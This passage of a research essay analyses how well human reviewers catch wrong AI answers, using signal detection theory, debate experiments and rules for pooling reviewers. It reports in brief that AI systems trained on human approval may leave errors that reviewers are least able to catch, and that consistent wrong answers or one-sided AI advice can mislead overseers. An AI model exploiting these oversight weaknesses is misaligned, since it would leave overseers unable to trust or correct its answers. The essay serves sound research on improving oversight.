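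Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Every question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, questioned GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, and then answered again. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer.

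Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The two groups' improvement did not differ significantly, but those who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong.

In the second experiment, people had more time and could search the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read a reasoned answer from GPT-4 (again right 75% of the time), and updated their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgement. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help. Ten other people who did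 the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching the questions, even when those answers were wrong. This was true even of the later participants, who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's reasoning, even though a wrong answer can contain many true claims. The experiment does not establish that confirmation bias was the cause, because some of the online material may itself have been misleading. A cleaner test would compare these participants with people who researched the same questions without knowing which answer GPT-4 had chosen.

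### Sensitivity, criterion and the weight given to AI advice

An accuracy of 71% does not tell a developer whether reviewers failed to notice errors or were reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study how people notice faint sounds, separates the two. Here the signal is a wrong AI answer. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. Then

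d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given proportion lies, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the theory, each answer gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, and the reviewer rejects the answer when that impression is strong enough. These impressions have a standard deviation of 1, and their average is d′ higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and one with a positive criterion leans towards accepting answers.

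In the first experiment, participants overruled the model on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong, a hit rate of 37.5%. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have rejected about 18% of its right answers. For a reviewer with these average rates, d′ is −0.32 + 0.92 = 0.60 and the criterion is ½ × (0.32 + 0.92) = 0.62. Such a reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly and leans towards accepting the model's answers.

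The true sensitivity may be lower. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the conversation. Without those cases, the hit rate falls to 30% and d′ to 0.40, though the model may also have talked some people out of right answers.

One might call the positive criterion automation bias. But the best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs:

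best criterion = ln[(share right × cost of a needless rejection) / (share wrong × cost of a missed error)] / d′.

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion for this reviewer is ln(3)/0.60, or 1.83. The reviewer would then reject only 6% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly more often than someone who accepts everything. By this standard, the participants trusted the AI too little. A criterion of 0.62 would be best for someone who considers a missed error about twice as bad as a needless rejection.

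Recchia and colleagues also used these data to measure how much weight people give to AI advice. Their measure was the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a participant gave to the model's answer. The average change was 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. These changes would move someone who starts at 50% to 82% and 69%, respectively.

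A person who knows only that the model is right 75% of the time should move their log-odds toward its answer by ln(3), or about 1.10. The participants moved by 1.33 on average, but they had also asked the model questions, so the difference is not necessarily an error. Those who had read arguments for both answers moved by 1.07, and the others by 1.60.

Estimating these numbers for a single reviewer takes a lot of data. Four questions are too few to estimate d′. With 48 questions, 12 of them with wrong AI answers, a d′ estimate of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.44. Halving that error would take about 190 questions.

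The form of the model is also uncertain. The copying model that fits the radiologists' results also fits these two rates exactly if participants copied the AI about 45% of the time. Any reasonable model with two parameters can match two rates, so an exact fit is not evidence for either model.

### Where the classical biases would appear

No classical bias parameter corresponds to d′, which depends mainly on what the reviewer knows and how visible the errors are. Present bias could lower d′ indirectly by making the reviewer spend less time on each check.

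Loss aversion could affect the criterion. If a reviewer experiences accepting a right answer as a gain, accepting a wrong one as a loss, and rejecting an answer as no change, then λ multiplies the weight of a missed error and lowers the criterion by ln(λ)/d′. For the reviewer with a d′ of 0.60, the criterion falls by 1.35 if λ is 2.25, but by only 0.11 if λ is 1.07. If the reviewer instead sees both kinds of mistake as losses, λ cancels and the criterion stays the same. A developer would therefore need to know each reviewer's reference point before using a published λ.

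The developer cannot infer λ from the criterion either. A λ of 2.25 has the same effect on this reviewer as a belief that 43% of answers are wrong instead of 25%, or a considered view that missed errors matter 2.25 times as much. A reviewer who has seen few errors may also expect too few, which raises the criterion and could hide the effect of λ entirely.

Anchoring and the weight people give to AI advice both describe a pull towards something that another person or system has supplied. But a developer can't use a weight estimated from judges' reactions to random numbers to work out how much to reduce a reviewer's trust when the AI is right three times out of four.

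The design of the review tool can also change the measured criterion. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants decided whether court cases met a list of requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. After ten minutes on a case, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. This rule would make slow reviewers look lenient, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms, whatever they thought of the case.

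### How an AI's answer differs from a gamble

A gamble in a psychology experiment consists of a few amounts and usually their probabilities, which a participant can read in seconds. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), people who oversee AI systems often have to judge long texts or code without a single correct answer to compare them with. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, also produce plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. Users who must keep approving an agent's next step stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. λ and γ can be applied to a text, code or a plan only if the reviewer first turns it into possible outcomes and probabilities, which different reviewers may do differently.

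Reviewers also lack knowledge that participants in gambling experiments have. Someone who rejects a favourable bet has seen everything relevant to the decision, so it makes sense to explain the choice by their preferences or biases. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people's initial answers were barely better than guesses. Most of their mistakes at that point probably came from not knowing relevant facts, such as those about contract law, which a bias correction cannot supply.

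AI answers also differ from the gambles used in psychology experiments because developers train AI systems partly to produce answers that people approve of, whereas experimenters don't usually select gambles by how well they mislead people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a reviewer's d′ can fall from one model to the next even though the reviewer has not changed. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, which used models from 2023, many participants caught errors by getting the model to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this won't work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

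Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation weakens the skills oversight requires, so even a reviewer who was measured accurately may need to be measured again after some months on the job.

### Procedures that reduce errors

A developer can try to prevent a reviewer's errors or make them cancel out, instead of modelling them and correcting for them afterwards. This is the main approach in AISI's agenda, which treats systematic human error as a problem of mechanism design. That means choosing rules under which imperfect judgements still lead to good results. One question in the agenda is whether training improves when developers give more weight to confident judgements, pool several raters, let raters discuss their views or give them more time. Another is whether people who get help from weaker AI systems ignore it or follow it too closely.

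In 2026, researchers from the Institute and Harvard set out a broader programme. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People hold different values and disagree about them.
- Reviewers can concentrate on only so much and check only so many outputs.
- People have a limited ability to work out what would have happened otherwise.
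- Reviewers struggle to verify work that goes beyond their own expertise.

Bias parameters mainly address the first of these, and a parameter borrowed from psychology is likely to fail when a judgement depends on context. Disagreement about values may not be an error, so neither correcting for bias nor better fact-finding would settle it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested several procedures with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and chose again. The debate raised their accuracy from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6%, not far above it. When participants could instead question a single copy that argued for an assigned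 answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their confidence increased. In another condition, a group discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Judges who had read a debate were more often correct when they were confident. Of all their judgements, 61.3% were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of the judgements met this threshold, and a developer who dropped the rest might lose most of the data on difficult questions. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy when the procedure itself inflates it, as one-sided advice did in this experiment and online research did in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues. A developer who weights judgements by confidence should therefore first check that confident reviewers are more accurate under the same procedure.

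### What pooling can and cannot correct

The effect of pooling judgements depends on the rule for combining them. The table shows results for reviewers with the average rates from the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, on the assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0% | 0% | 75% |
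| One reviewer decides | 37.5% | 18% | 71% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 32% | 9% | 76% |
| Reject if any of three objects | 76% | 45% | 60% |

A majority vote is more accurate than a single reviewer but lets more errors through, because each reviewer misses most errors and a majority is even more likely to miss them. If missed errors do much more harm than needless rejections, it is better to reject an answer whenever any reviewer objects, even though this rule has the lowest accuracy in the table.

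Real reviewers' errors are not independent, particularly if they have all read the same AI answer. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants without the research list averaged 74% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If all the questions had been equally hard, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread suggests that participants tended to get the same questions wrong, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most voters share. Scores varied much more among the ten people who saw no AI answer, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the best two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

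Pooling votes in the debate experiment raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.3% for individual judgements to 62.5% for groups. The larger rise in group accuracy, from 43.1% to 62.5%, compares votes before and after the debate, so it measures the effect of the debate. If errors were independent, a majority vote among three people would have reached about 67%, but there were too few groups to rule out chance as the reason for the shortfall. Weighting the votes by confidence raised group accuracy to 65.3%. The percentages imply about 72 groups, so weighting produced a net gain of only two correct group decisions.

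Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges. When every judge was a copy of the same model, increasing the panel from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that combined different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the idea that pooling judgments works only when judges make different errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the personas were responsible.

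### The case for each approach

A developer can test a procedure by comparing accuracy with and without it on questions with known answers, without knowing which bias causes the errors or how strong it is. A procedure can also supply missing information, as a debate does when one side points out a fact the judge did not know. But plausible procedures can fail, as the list of research points did, and good ones take time. Three reviewers use three times as much reviewer time as one, and a debate takes longer to read than a single answer.

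Once a model of reviewers' biases exists, applying it takes less work than running debates. It can also be used on judgements that a developer has already collected, whereas a million old ratings can't be made again after a debate. Modelling can also help with errors that all reviewers share, which pooling their judgements does not remove. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, calls for research on interpreting and correcting biases in human feedback, and points out that researchers have rarely applied the literature on biases to judgements of open-ended text.

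Procedural changes and models of human bias are compatible. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the way arguments were presented influenced 369 debate judges, and they recommend using procedural changes to complement models of human bias. Even choosing between a majority vote and a rule that one objection is enough requires a simple human model, because the choice depends on the reviewers' hit and false alarm rates. A developer can estimate those rates by mixing questions with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, and repeat the measurement whenever the AI system, the review tool or the team changes.
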